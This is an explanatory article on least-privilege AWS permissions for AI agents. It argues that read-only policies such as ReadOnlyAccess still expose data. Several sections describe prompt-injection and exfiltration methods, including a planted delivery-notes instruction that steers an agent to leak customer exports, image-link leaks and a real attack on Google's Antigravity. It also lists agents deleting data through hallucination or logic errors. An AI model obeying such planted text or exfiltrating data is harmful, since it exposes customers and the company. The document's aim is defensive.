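# Least-privilege design for AI agents holding cloud credentials: why read-only access is not enough

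## Cloud permissions and the agents that hold them

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers, storage and databases, which customers control by sending requests over the internet. Each request comes from an identity that represents a person or a program, and the provider checks that identity's permissions before carrying out the request. Some of these programs are now AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools in a loop, reading the result of each call before choosing the next.

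Least-privilege design means giving an agent an identity that can do what its job requires and nothing more. The cloud provider cannot tell whether a request makes sense. If the identity has the permission, the request succeeds, whether the agent understood its task, misread it, or followed an instruction that an outsider planted in a document. The obvious first precaution is read-only access, which keeps the agent from deleting a database but not from reading the payroll and passing the figures to someone else.

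For example, an online shop running on AWS might have an agent that investigates failures in its order service, the program that accepts customers' orders. When an engineer asks why orders stopped at 2:10, the agent needs metrics, which are counts and timings such as orders per minute, errors and response times. It also needs one log group (AWS's term for a named collection of log lines), where the order service records what it did, and one folder in the shop's file storage, where the service leaves a report each time it crashes.

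The same AWS account also holds exports of customer records, a payroll table, the password to the main database, and the stored memory of a second agent that the shop uses for a different task. Investigating a failed order doesn't require reading any of these.

### How AWS decides on one request

When an agent asks AWS to read a file, such as a crash report, AWS's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), checks the request. AWS's *How IAM works* describes the steps. IAM first matches the agent's credentials to a principal, the human or machine identity making the request. AWS then assembles a request context, which consists of the requested action, the resource involved, details of the principal, and circumstances such as the time and network address. IAM uses this context to determine which policies, the documents that list permissions, apply to the request.

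AWS refuses any request that no policy allows, which it calls an implicit deny. An allow in an applicable policy permits the request unless an applicable policy also denies it. This written refusal, called an explicit deny, overrides any number of allows. According to AWS (2025), the enforcement code first checks every applicable policy for explicit denies and refuses the request if it finds one. The only identity outside this scheme is the account's root user, the owner's own login, which starts with full access.

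The two kinds of deny behave differently when someone changes the setup later. Anyone who can attach policies can undo an implicit deny by attaching one more policy with an allow in it. An explicit deny survives that. It also follows that allows add up: if the agent's identity already carries a broad policy, putting a narrow one beside it takes nothing away. (AWS has other kinds of policy that cap what an allow can grant.)

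Refusal by default is much older than the cloud. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included it among eight design principles as "fail-safe defaults" and credited the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. They argued that people are more likely to notice a missing permission than an excessive one. If the shop's engineers start with no permissions and forget to allow the log group, the first investigation fails and somebody fixes the policy. If they instead allow everything except a list of exceptions and leave the payroll table off that list, the agent still works, and the mistake can go unnoticed for years.

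### One statement, line by line

A policy consists of statements. One that would let the agent read its crash reports looks like this:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-diagnostics/order-service/*",
  "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:SecureTransport": "true" } }
}
```

`Effect` is either Allow or Deny.

`Action` names an operation that a service offers. The prefix `s3` stands for Amazon S3, the file-storage service, and `GetObject` is the operation that returns a file's contents. Listing the files in a folder and deleting a file are separate actions.

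`Resource` identifies what the action may be used on. A resource is any object inside a service, such as a file, a table or a virtual server, and AWS gives each one a structured name called an Amazon Resource Name (ARN). The ARN here refers to the `order-service` folder in a storage container (a "bucket") called `shop-diagnostics`. The star at the end matches anything, so the statement covers every file in that folder.

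`Condition` is optional and limits when the statement applies. Here, the request has to arrive over an encrypted connection. If a statement sets several conditions, all of them must hold.

The statement doesn't need to mention customer exports or payroll, because access to them is denied by default. But small changes would make it dangerous. If its resource were `"*"`, it would open every file in every bucket the account owns, including customer exports. If its action were `s3:*`, it would also allow deletion. Some actions can only be allowed with `"*"` as the resource. According to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, actions in the virtual server rental service whose names begin with "Describe" do not accept individual resource names, so a policy that allows one of them allows it for every server.

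### Roles and the policies attached to them

A policy has no effect until someone attaches it to an identity, and for a program that identity is usually a role. AWS's *IAM roles* defines a role as an identity that has permissions but no password or permanent keys. A principal that takes on the role receives temporary credentials. While using the role, it has the role's permissions instead of its own.

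The role has a trust policy, which lists who may assume it, and a separate identity policy, which lists the actions it may perform and on which resources. For the order-service agent, the trust policy would name the AWS service that runs the agent, and the identity policy would hold the statement above and a few like it for the metrics and the log group. An error in the trust policy can let the wrong party assume the agent's role, while an error in the identity policy can let the agent reach the wrong data.

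The shop can write the identity policy itself or attach an existing managed policy, which is reusable and can serve many roles at once. AWS writes and maintains a large set of managed policies. The best known for this purpose is ReadOnlyAccess, which grants read access to almost all AWS services. Only AWS can edit the policies it manages, and AWS's *Managed policies and inline policies* uses ReadOnlyAccess as an example. When AWS launches a new service, it adds read permissions for that service to the policy, and every role that carries the policy gains them. An agent's access can therefore grow without any change by the shop. AWS advises that customer-written policies are generally the better choice, since its own usually grant broad administrative or read-only permissions.

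### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege also comes from the 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. They compared the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know".

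Saltzer and Schroeder divided security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and unauthorized denial of use. A read-only policy addresses modification and the kinds of denial of use that depend on changing or deleting something, but it does not address release. They added that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, which describes an agent with valid credentials fairly well.

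They also acknowledged a limit that cloud permissions share. Most protection systems control only whether a program gets information. Controlling what happens to it afterwards, which they called "putting strings on information", was rare in 1975, and the mechanisms were incomplete. Similarly, once AWS has returned the contents of a file, the identity policy that allowed the read doesn't control where the contents go.

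### The confused deputy

Least privilege was framed around accidents and misuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) named a different failure, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of somebody who has none. The paper tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there wrote statistics about its own use to a file in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

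Hardy looked for the line of code at fault and found none. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the engineers gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to mark which one a given write relied on. He proposed replacing names with capabilities, tokens that identify a file and carry the authority to use it, so that users could hand over only files they were entitled to write.

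An agent with a cloud role is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts on people's requests using permissions that some of them lack, and AWS checks the role's permissions. If a temporary worker without payroll access can question the order-service agent, and the agent's role can read the payroll table, then in practice the worker can read it too. Kenneth Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* (2026), goes further and argues that an agent can be confused without any configuration error, because natural-language instructions steer its behaviour and other people can supply them.

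### Text that the agent reads

Prompt injection means putting text into material that an agent will read so that the text changes what the agent does. The Record, a news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The order-service agent is exposed through the logs it reads. If a customer's order fails and the service logs the order in full, the agent's input can include whatever the customer typed into the delivery-notes box, even if the customer has no AWS account.

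Developers try to detect instructions planted in data, and they train models to rank real instructions above anything in the data that resembles one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says these methods lay a distinction between instructions and data over a technology that does not inherently have one. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". It advises developers to reduce the risk and impact instead of hoping for a fix, and to reconsider using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes this advice.

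A narrow role limits the impact of an injection but does not make it less likely to succeed. It also provides a check that does not depend on the model. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that a guard that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, and that attackers can search systematically for inputs that get through. IAM applies the same policy however persuasive the injected text is.

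### Why an agent needs a tighter role than a program

A reviewer can set permissions for an ordinary program by reading its source code, listing the calls it makes to AWS and granting those. This method fails for agents because they choose their actions at run time. In *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (2026), AWS observes that analysing an agent's code reveals which tools are available, but not which ones the agent will call or what it will do with them. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps, whose developers can declare permissions in advance because an app has a fixed purpose. An agent's purpose depends on the instruction it receives. An agent told to comment on an issue in a software project needs write access to that issue's comments, but no longer needs it when told to summarise the same issue.

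The order-service agent is an easier case than that. All its tasks are versions of the same question about the same service, so the shop can write down what the agent needs before it runs. But the agent still chooses which individual calls to make. An engineer who opened the wrong bucket would probably notice after a file or two, whereas AWS notes that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds.

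From this AWS draws a principle, "Assume all granted permissions could be used". The designer of a role is to ask how much harm the agent could do outside its intended use, and to set permissions by the answer. AWS names four ways an agent can end up there:

- **Hallucination.** An agent that cleans up temporary files takes production data for temporary data and deletes it.
- **Prompt injection.** An outsider's text directs an agent that queries database tables to write to them or delete from them.
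- **Logic error.** An agent that analyses storage costs wrongly concludes that nobody uses certain production data, and deletes it to save money.
- **Tool poisoning.** An agent connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and someone has tampered with a component of that server. The tool uses the agent's permissions to read sensitive files and copy them to the attacker.

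AWS gives no figures for how often any of these happens, but the principle doesn't depend on them because it concerns what a permission makes possible. The choice of examples is a bigger problem, because the same causes also affect reads, yet three of the four examples end in writing or deletion. A reader could conclude that read-only access, which AWS recommends as the default where a task allows, removes most of the danger. The order-service agent could still mistake the customer exports for crash reports and paste rows from them into an incident ticket that half the company can open. It could theorize that the failures follow staff shifts and open the payroll table to check. A line in a log could contain an instruction to retrieve the other agent's memory.

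### Whose credentials the agent uses

How much the principle of least privilege limits an agent depends on where the agent runs. A coding assistant such as Claude Code or Amazon's Kiro runs on a developer's own machine and uses credentials the developer chooses. According to AWS, developers often choose whatever is already available, such as a personal administrator role, a role the whole team shares, or sometimes a production role. People are given such broad permissions on the understanding that they will use judgement about what to delete and when, but the agent inherits the permissions without that judgement. Restricting only the agent's tools does little to help, because these assistants can usually run shell commands, which go straight to AWS with the developer's credentials.

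A hosted agent runs on infrastructure that the organisation manages, such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents. It works under an execution role that someone configures when setting up the environment. A security team can see this role in one place, but the same role covers everything the agent does. AgentCore's runtime settings can't narrow it for a single task, although the agent's code can request narrower temporary credentials.

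The order-service agent is hosted, so somebody at the shop has to choose its execution role before it can run. To write policy statements for the metrics, the log group and the folder, they have to look up action names and ARNs, and they will probably get one wrong at the first attempt. Attaching ReadOnlyAccess takes a minute, and the agent works straight away.

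## What managed read-only policies allow

ReadOnlyAccess prevents a lot of damage. AWS describes it as a policy for viewing resources and their attributes, without functions that create or delete them. If the order-service agent has only this policy, mistakes last year's orders for temporary files and tries to delete them, the request fails because no policy allows it. AWS's advice to prefer read-only access is sound for preventing changes to data.

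The policy also saves work. AWS acknowledges that custom policies take time and expertise to write. It suggests that a team can attach a managed policy first, watch which permissions the role uses, and then write a narrower policy. *Keep Your S3 Safe from CloudTrail Auditors* (2022), from the security company Tenable, describes a "very probable risk" that teams forget or postpone the replacement. That seems likely with the order-service agent, since it would keep answering questions well and nothing would prompt anyone to revisit its permissions.

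AWS warns in its entry for ReadOnlyAccess that anyone with the policy can also read the data in storage services such as S3 and DynamoDB, an AWS database service.

### Descriptions and contents

AWS publishes the whole policy, so anyone can check how far that warning extends. AWS's reference page *ReadOnlyAccess* gives the text of version 185, dated 18 May 2026. The policy has three statements, two of which are long alphabetical lists of actions, with well over a thousand entries between them. All three have `"*"` as their resource, so they apply to everything in the account. AWS could hardly have listed specific resources, because it issues the same text to all its customers and doesn't know their bucket names.

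Many of the entries also end in a star. `s3:Get*` matches every S3 action whose name begins with "Get", including the `GetObject` that returns a crash report. It will also match any "Get" action that AWS later adds to S3. The agent's access to services with entries like this can therefore grow without a change in the version number.

For an agent, the important difference is between a metadata read, which returns a description of a resource, and a data read, which returns its contents. Metadata reads can show that a payroll table exists, how large it is and who created it, but finding out what the warehouse manager earns takes a data read. ReadOnlyAccess allows both kinds for many services, and an action's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. `dynamodb:Describe*` returns facts about tables, while `support:DescribeCommunications` returns a company's correspondence with AWS's support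 staff. If the shop used Amazon Cognito to sign customers in, `cognito-idp:List*` would let the agent list those customers, with details such as their email addresses.

These are some of the data reads in version 185:

| Kind of data | Examples of entries | What they return |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | `s3:Get*`, `mediastore:GetObject` | The contents of files |
| Database rows | `dynamodb:Query`, `dynamodb:Scan`, `cassandra:Select`, `healthlake:ReadResource` | Rows and records, in HealthLake's case medical ones |
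| Messages and streams | `sqs:Receive*`, `kinesis:Get*` | Messages waiting in queues, and records passing between programs |
| Logs | `logs:FilterLogEvents`, `logs:StartLiveTail`, `cloudtrail:LookupEvents` | Log lines, and the history of requests in the account |
| Source code and container images | `codecommit:GitPull`, `ecr:BatchGet*`, `lambda:Get*` | Program code, and the packages from which servers start programs |
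| Agents' memory | `bedrock-agentcore:GetMemoryRecord`, `bedrock-agentcore:RetrieveMemoryRecords` | What an agent has stored from earlier work |

A DynamoDB query fetches the rows that share a particular key, so the caller has to know that key. A scan reads the whole table and requires only the table's name, which the caller can get through `dynamodb:List*`.

The policy lists each AgentCore action separately, without wildcards, so AWS chose to include the memory reads. The contents of an agent's memory are also harder to assess than those of a table. The shop knows what columns its payroll table has, but what the second agent remembers depends on what people have told it, and some of them may have typed in things that shouldn't be in any database.

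Other entries concern the company itself. `invoicing:GetInvoicePDF` returns AWS's invoices, `tax:GetTaxRegistrationDocument` returns tax registration documents, and `payments:GetPaymentInstrument` returns details of how the company pays. An agent investigating a failed order is unlikely to need any of these.

The policy does not give an agent access to all data. For relational databases, which programs query in SQL, the agent can describe the servers and download their logs, but it cannot run queries. If the shop's main database is relational, the agent still needs the database's own password to read its contents. In AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and keys, the policy lets the agent read the names and descriptions of secrets but not their values, although some other permissions in the policy do let it retrieve credentials.

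### Reads with side effects

AWS's description is right that the policy contains nothing that deletes a resource. Some of the actions do more than return information, however.

The permission most likely to cause trouble for the order-service agent is `sqs:Receive*`. SQS is AWS's message-queue service. One program puts messages into a queue, and another takes them out and processes them. When a program receives a message, SQS normally hides it from other programs for a while so that two programs don't process the same order. If the shop passes its orders through such a queue and the agent receives a few messages while investigating why orders have stopped, those orders wait until the messages become visible again.

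Several entries let an agent start or stop operations. `config:Deliver*` lets it make the AWS Config service write a snapshot of the account's settings to a storage bucket. `logs:StartQuery` starts a search of log groups, and `logs:StopQuery` stops one. The policy doesn't limit `logs:StopQuery` to searches the agent started, so an agent could cancel a search that an engineer is running during the same incident.

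Some permissions in managed read-only policies cost money to use. `polly:SynthesizeSpeech` generates spoken audio from text, although the policy is meant for reading data. The Comprehend and Rekognition permissions let the caller submit text and images for analysis. AWS charges for these services by use, and for log searches by the amount of data scanned. One investigation would probably cost little, but an agent stuck in a loop could keep making calls and run up a noticeable bill.

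The third statement in the policy allows `s3express:CreateSession`, which opens a session in one of the faster types of S3 storage. A program needs a session before it can read any files there, but the same action can also open a session for writing. The policy's only condition therefore limits the action to read-only sessions.

### What an encryption key can keep closed

Encryption can protect some of the data that the policy exposes. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) holds the keys that other AWS services use to encrypt stored data. A customer can let a service use its default key, or create a customer-managed key and decide who may use it. Decrypting with a key requires the `kms:Decrypt` permission, which version 185 doesn't include. The policy's KMS entries are `kms:Describe*`, `kms:Get*` and `kms:List*`, which let the agent find out which keys exist.

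Tenable recommends customer-managed keys for sensitive data in S3 because a principal without `kms:Decrypt` on the key can't read the contents, whatever its S3 permissions. If the shop encrypts its customer exports this way, reading one requires both `s3:GetObject` and `kms:Decrypt`. A role with only ReadOnlyAccess has the first but not the second, so the request fails.

A default key gives no such protection against a principal inside the account. *AWS ReadOnlyAccess* (2021), an article by the security-testing company SpecterOps, shows this for Parameter Store, where AWS customers keep settings and often passwords. A role with ReadOnlyAccess could read encrypted values in plain text, although nobody had granted it permission to decrypt them. According to a correction in the article, this works only when the value was encrypted with the default key.

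Whether a customer-managed key stops the agent from reading data depends on whose permission the service uses to decrypt it, which varies by service. If the caller must have `kms:Decrypt`, the key blocks an agent that lacks it. If the service decrypts under its own permission and checks only whether the caller may read the resource, the key doesn't restrict the agent. Before relying on a key to protect the payroll table or the second agent's memory, the shop should try to read the data with the agent's own role and see whether the read fails.

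Even in S3, the encryption key protects the contents of files but not their names. The agent can still list the bucket, and a file name such as "customers-in-arrears-november" reveals information even if the agent cannot read the file.

In practice, many teams use one customer-managed key for everything in the account. If that key encrypts both the crash reports and the customer exports, an agent that has to read the crash reports needs `kms:Decrypt` on the key, which also lets it decrypt the exports. Encryption protects the exports from the agent only if they have a separate key.

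Allows from different policies add up, so a second managed policy can grant access that the first leaves out. The AWS policy AWSSecretsManagerClientReadOnlyAccess, created in November 2025, allows a role to retrieve secrets from Secrets Manager and decrypt them. Someone who saw two policies with "ReadOnlyAccess" in their names on one role could easily mistake this one for a subset of the other.

### Subtracting from a broad policy

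A team that wants the convenience of ReadOnlyAccess without all of its permissions might keep the policy and explicitly deny the ones it doesn't want. This can fail even though explicit denies override allows, as SpecterOps describes in a fictional scenario based on several real AWS environments.

In the scenario, a company gives all its software engineers and testers one role, which has ReadOnlyAccess plus write access to a few places. An engineer notices that everybody with the role can list all the users, groups and policies in the account, which would help an intruder choose a target. The team adds an explicit deny for every IAM action, which blocks these requests, as intended.

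But the company also uses AWS Config, which keeps a record of how each resource in the account is set up, including users, roles and policies. ReadOnlyAccess allows `config:SelectResourceConfig`, which searches that record, so anybody with the role can retrieve the full text of the policies. The deny doesn't prevent this because it applies only to actions whose names begin with `iam:`.

AWS added the Config action in version 61 of the policy, on 6 February 2020. A team that wrote its deny in January 2020 could have tested it thoroughly and found no way around it. The deny would have stopped protecting them in February, even though nobody at the company had changed anything or agreed to an update.

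The case is limited as evidence. Config is off by default, although SpecterOps had seen several environments that used it. The leaked data was metadata about permissions, not customer records. The weakness is also well known now, though AWS still includes the action in version 185.

There is usually more than one way to read the same data. Suppose a company denies its agent `dynamodb:Scan` on the payroll table. ReadOnlyAccess still allows `dynamodb:Query`, `dynamodb:BatchGet*` and `dynamodb:PartiQLSelect`, any of which can return rows from the table. If the table has a DAX cache in front of it, the agent can also use `dax:Scan`. Denying every DynamoDB action on the table would be better, but that wouldn't cover DAX or a copy of the payroll saved to a bucket.

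An omission from a deny list can go unnoticed, which is the weakness Saltzer and Schroeder saw in permitting by default. The team must also review the list whenever AWS changes the managed policy. SpecterOps's author admits to not understanding all of AWS's services, and the shop's engineers probably don't either. SpecterOps does accept the method for administrators' roles, where the aim is to remove a few sensitive actions from someone who needs nearly everything else. An explicit deny is also a good backstop for especially sensitive data, and Tenable recommends one on the bucket itself. But the order-service agent needs only metrics, one log group and one folder, so the team would have to deny almost the entire policy.

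### How often the policy changes

Keeping up with ReadOnlyAccess has become harder since that article. AWS updated the policy 60 times in its first five years, or about 12 times a year. From August 2021 to 21 July 2026, it made 110 updates, or about 22 a year, taking the policy from version 78 to version 188. The policy was at version 185 in May 2026, so the last three updates came within about nine weeks.

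The July text adds 14 read actions for AgentCore alone, including ones for agents' configuration bundles, tests and batch evaluations. It also keeps the memory reads from May. An agent that received ReadOnlyAccess in May could read all of this by late July.

Additions are also much more common than removals. In its documentation for CloudTrail, the service that records requests made in an account, AWS explains that its services do not remove permissions from managed policies, so that an update never breaks what a customer has built. As a result, the access an agent has through a managed policy tends to grow over time.

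AWS's policy for its own DevOps Agent, which investigates operational problems much as the order-service agent does, has grown in the same way. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, found that the policy reached version 8 on 26 June and version 9 on 2 July. AWS had removed no permissions since version 7 and had added permissions for several more services, including the cost and usage reports service. Customers can now also use ReadOnlyAccess in the agent's permission guardrails, according to Classmethod's *Around August 2026 AWS Latest News Blog Catch-Up* (2026).

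A team that has to keep using a managed policy can at least find out when it changes. zoph-io's *MAMIP*, an independent archive, checks AWS's managed policies every four hours on weekdays and sends alerts when they change. It tracks about 1,465 policies and lists ReadOnlyAccess as the most modified, with 97 versions in its records. However, an alert comes after the change has taken effect, and someone still has to work out what the new actions return.

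### Read-only policies for a single service

SpecterOps suggests narrower managed policies that each cover one service, but warns that they may still allow more than a role needs and may change.

The first was AWSCloudTrailReadOnlyAccess, a policy for people who audit an account's CloudTrail records. In February 2022, Tenable pointed out that all nine versions released so far had allowed `s3:GetObject` on all resources. Anyone with this policy could open any file in any bucket, unless a deny or a customer-managed key blocked access. They could also list the names of all the buckets. The file names were often in the CloudTrail records, since CloudTrail can log each read and write in S3.

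CloudTrail stores its records as files in a bucket that belongs to the customer, so an auditor needs to read files from that bucket. AWS could not name each customer's bucket in a policy meant for everybody, so it used a wildcard (`*`) instead. Tenable calls this the inherent problem with AWS managed policies. It proposed that customers use a copy of the policy with the name of their own CloudTrail bucket filled in, which changes only one line.

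Tenable also found several vendors that asked customers to attach the policy so that their products could inspect the customers' accounts. Tenable doubted that many customers read the policy or expected one for audit logs to give access to their files.

In June 2022, AWS replaced the policy with one called AWSCloudTrail_ReadOnlyAccess and dropped the permissions for S3, KMS and Lambda, a service that runs small programs called functions. The replacement contains only CloudTrail actions. This is an exception to AWS's rule of never removing permissions, though AWS made the reduction under a new policy name.

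The second policy, AWSLambda_ReadOnlyAccess, is still in use. According to AWS, its current text dates from July 2023. It allows every Lambda action that begins with "Get" or "List", including fetching a function's code. It also allows reading IAM roles and their attached policies, as well as stacks in CloudFormation, the service that sets up groups of resources from a written template. This additional access helps fill in the Lambda console's pages, but it goes well beyond what the policy's name suggests.

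The policy is tighter for logs, allowing log lines to be read only from log groups whose names begin with `/aws/lambda/`. AWS could write this limit because Lambda uses that prefix for its log groups by default, whereas a customer's own buckets and tables have no default naming pattern to base a limit on.

*From AWSLambda_ReadOnlyAccess to Full Compromise* describes how its author took over a deliberately misconfigured lab account in April 2026. One of the deliberate mistakes was a CloudFormation stack whose details included a server's administrator password. A user with only the AWSLambda_ReadOnlyAccess policy could read the password, log in to the server and take over the role the server ran under. That role could restore an older, more powerful version of its own policy, and the author ended up with full control of the account.

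The read-only policy allowed only the first part of this chain. The rest depended on two mistakes, which were storing the password in the stack and letting the server's role change its own permissions. Correcting either mistake, or removing the CloudFormation read from the policy, would have broken the chain. The lab test still shows that a metadata read can return a password when someone has put it in the wrong place, and that a role that can't change anything may find the credentials of one that can. ReadOnlyAccess includes the same CloudFormation and IAM reads.

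The author reported the policy to AWS, which replied that it was "functioning according to design" and that narrower permissions were the customer's responsibility. The author also searched all 1,474 AWS managed policies for the same seven IAM reads and found all seven in 19 policies. Twelve of those also had the CloudFormation reads. Most had names that suggest broad access, such as AdministratorAccess, but the Lambda policy did not.

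### Alternatives to ReadOnlyAccess

AWS has a managed policy, ViewOnlyAccess, that largely avoids data reads. In its entry for ReadOnlyAccess, AWS refers customers to ViewOnlyAccess if they don't want to open their storage services. An AWS support article says the policy lets users list and describe resources "without data read permissions". SecurityAudit, which AWS intends for people who check an account against security requirements, covers configuration data for many services and their logs.

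| Policy | What it reads, by AWS's description or text | Would it suit the order-service agent? |
|---|---|---|
| ReadOnlyAccess | Descriptions across almost all services, and the contents of many | It works, and reads far more than the agent needs |
| ViewOnlyAccess | Lists and descriptions | No, the agent could not open a crash report |
| SecurityAudit | Configuration data for many services, and their logs | Partly, but AWS designed it for reviewing a whole account |
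| AWSCloudTrail_ReadOnlyAccess | CloudTrail's settings and its record of requests | No, it has no metrics and no crash reports |
| AWSLambda_ReadOnlyAccess | Lambda functions and their logs, metrics, IAM roles, CloudFormation stacks | Only if the order service runs on Lambda, and then without the crash reports |

ViewOnlyAccess would be an improvement for an agent that draws up inventories or checks which servers are running. It still lets the agent describe resources throughout the account, and as the CloudFormation case shows, descriptions aren't always harmless. It wouldn't work for the order-service agent, whose job is mostly reading log lines and crash reports. That agent needs to read data from two resources and no others. No AWS managed policy can grant that, because AWS would have to know the name of the shop's bucket.

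### What the order-service agent could read

Suppose the shop attaches ReadOnlyAccess anyway. The agent gets its metrics, its log group and its crash reports, and the investigation goes ahead.

The agent can also open the customer exports, because they are stored in S3 and `s3:Get*` covers them as well as the crash reports. Encrypting the exports with their own customer-managed key would stop the agent if its role had no permission to use that key.

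The agent can also read payroll if the shop keeps it in a DynamoDB table. It can find the table's name with `dynamodb:List*` and read every row with `dynamodb:Scan`. If payroll were in the shop's relational database instead, this policy alone would not be enough, because the agent would first need the database password.

The second agent's memory is in AgentCore. The order-service agent could find the store with `bedrock-agentcore:ListMemories` and search it with `bedrock-agentcore:RetrieveMemoryRecords`. It could then read what people had told the second agent, even if they had never dealt with the order service and didn't know that another agent could read it.

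## How data leaves through an agent that can only read

None of those reads changes anything in the shop's account, and so far none of the data has left the company. It leaves when the agent sends it elsewhere, which requires no write permission in the account. Once AWS has returned a customer export, its contents are in the agent's context (the text the model is working from) or in the memory of the machine that runs the agent. If the agent puts a customer's address into a request to an outside website, that request isn't an AWS API call, so IAM doesn't check it.

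Exfiltration is moving data to someone who isn't entitled to it. A read-only policy prevents some forms of it, such as making a bucket public, but doesn't prevent an agent from reading data and then sending it.

### Three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three things that together let an outsider steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
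- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", knows of no reliable way to stop a model from following planted instructions. He therefore advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

A single tool can give an agent all three capabilities. Willison's example is the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An agent using it could read issues that anyone can file on a public project, read private code, and open a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that exposes the private code to outsiders.

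The order-service agent has to read untrusted content, because its job is to read logs of what customers typed. It can do without access to most private data, though not all. If the order service logs failed orders in full, the one log group the agent needs contains some customers' names and addresses. The agent also has more ways to send data out than its role of answering engineers' questions suggests.

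### One failed order

Suppose the agent has ReadOnlyAccess, and the shop has given it a tool that fetches web pages so it can check whether the payment provider is reporting an outage.

An outsider places an order that is bound to fail. In the delivery-notes box, they write a paragraph for the agent that looks like a diagnostic note. They attribute such failures to damaged customer records and tell whoever is investigating to check the latest customer export and report the affected rows to a web address. The order service logs the order along with the note.

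The next morning an engineer asks why some orders failed overnight. The agent reads the log group, as it should, and the note enters its context. If the model treats the note as part of the investigation, it lists the buckets, finds the exports and opens one. It then fetches the web address with a few customers' details appended, and the site's owner reads them in the site's records. The engineer may well still get a sensible answer about the failed orders.

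The attacker didn't need to know any bucket names, because the agent could look them up. The policy allowed every read. If the role had been limited to the log group and the crash reports, the request for the export would have failed, whatever the model did. The attacker might still have obtained some log lines.

PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated an attack of this kind in 2025 against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Willison reports in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the hostile text was in letters one pixel high on a web page offering an integration guide. The text led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by opening a malicious site in a browser, an action most people would class as reading.

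### How likely an attempt is to work

The attack on the shop could fail because the model might not act on the note. But models don't behave identically each time, so a note that fails once might work later.

Public reports show that such thefts are possible more clearly than they show how often they succeed. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Amazon Q, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and three more from the weeks before the article appeared. The problem isn't confined to one vendor or one model. Researchers found these cases by looking for attacks that worked, and the list doesn't count failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out, which suggests that restricting outbound data may be a more dependable control.

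Willison calls catching 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, as with the 99% guard that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, and getting past the filter doesn't guarantee that the model follows the injected instructions, but an attacker can easily make 20 attempts by placing orders in an online shop.

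### The agent's answer

The simplest way for data to leave is in the agent's answer. If the temporary worker from the earlier example asks about payroll and the agent replies with the data, it has reached someone who shouldn't have it, without involving any network control. The same happens when the agent posts such an answer to a widely read incident ticket.

An agent's answer can also send data to someone other than the person reading it. Willison points out that loading an image, or offering a link for the user to click, can do this. A web address can contain arbitrary text after the name of the site. If the answer includes an image whose address ends in a customer's phone number, the engineer's chat window requests the image and so sends the number to whoever runs the site. A link sends the number only if the engineer clicks it.

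The shop can close this route by displaying answers as plain text, or by blocking images and links that lead to outside sites. Data can still leave in the text of the answer, which has to reach the person who asked. The shop can protect against that only by restricting who may question the agent and what it can read.

### Tools that send

Email and web fetching are the obvious tools for sending data out, and the best control is to remove them, because text in a log can't make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. The order-service agent doesn't need email, and the shop could replace the general web-fetching tool with one that retrieves the payment provider's status page and accepts no address from the model.

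It can be hard to tell which tools to remove, because a tool's name may not reveal who sees its output. A ticketing tool is no longer internal once someone configures it to email ticket updates to customers. An MCP server run by another company receives whatever the agent passes to it, and the shop can't control what the server does with that data.

An agent that can run code doesn't need a sending tool, either. The code can make its own network requests.

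### Code sandboxes and outbound allowlists

AgentCore includes Code Interpreter, which runs code that an agent writes. The order-service agent might use it to chart errors by the minute. According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026), malicious code could get in through prompt injection, through tampering with one of the more than 270 packages that come with the tool, or through a request worded so that the model writes the harmful part itself.

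The network mode determines what the code can reach. Public mode lets it reach the whole internet. Sandbox mode allows only limited access to AWS. VPC mode connects it to the customer's virtual private cloud, a private network inside AWS where the customer decides what is reachable. Agents can also run in a VPC, where they have no internet access unless the customer adds a route, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*.

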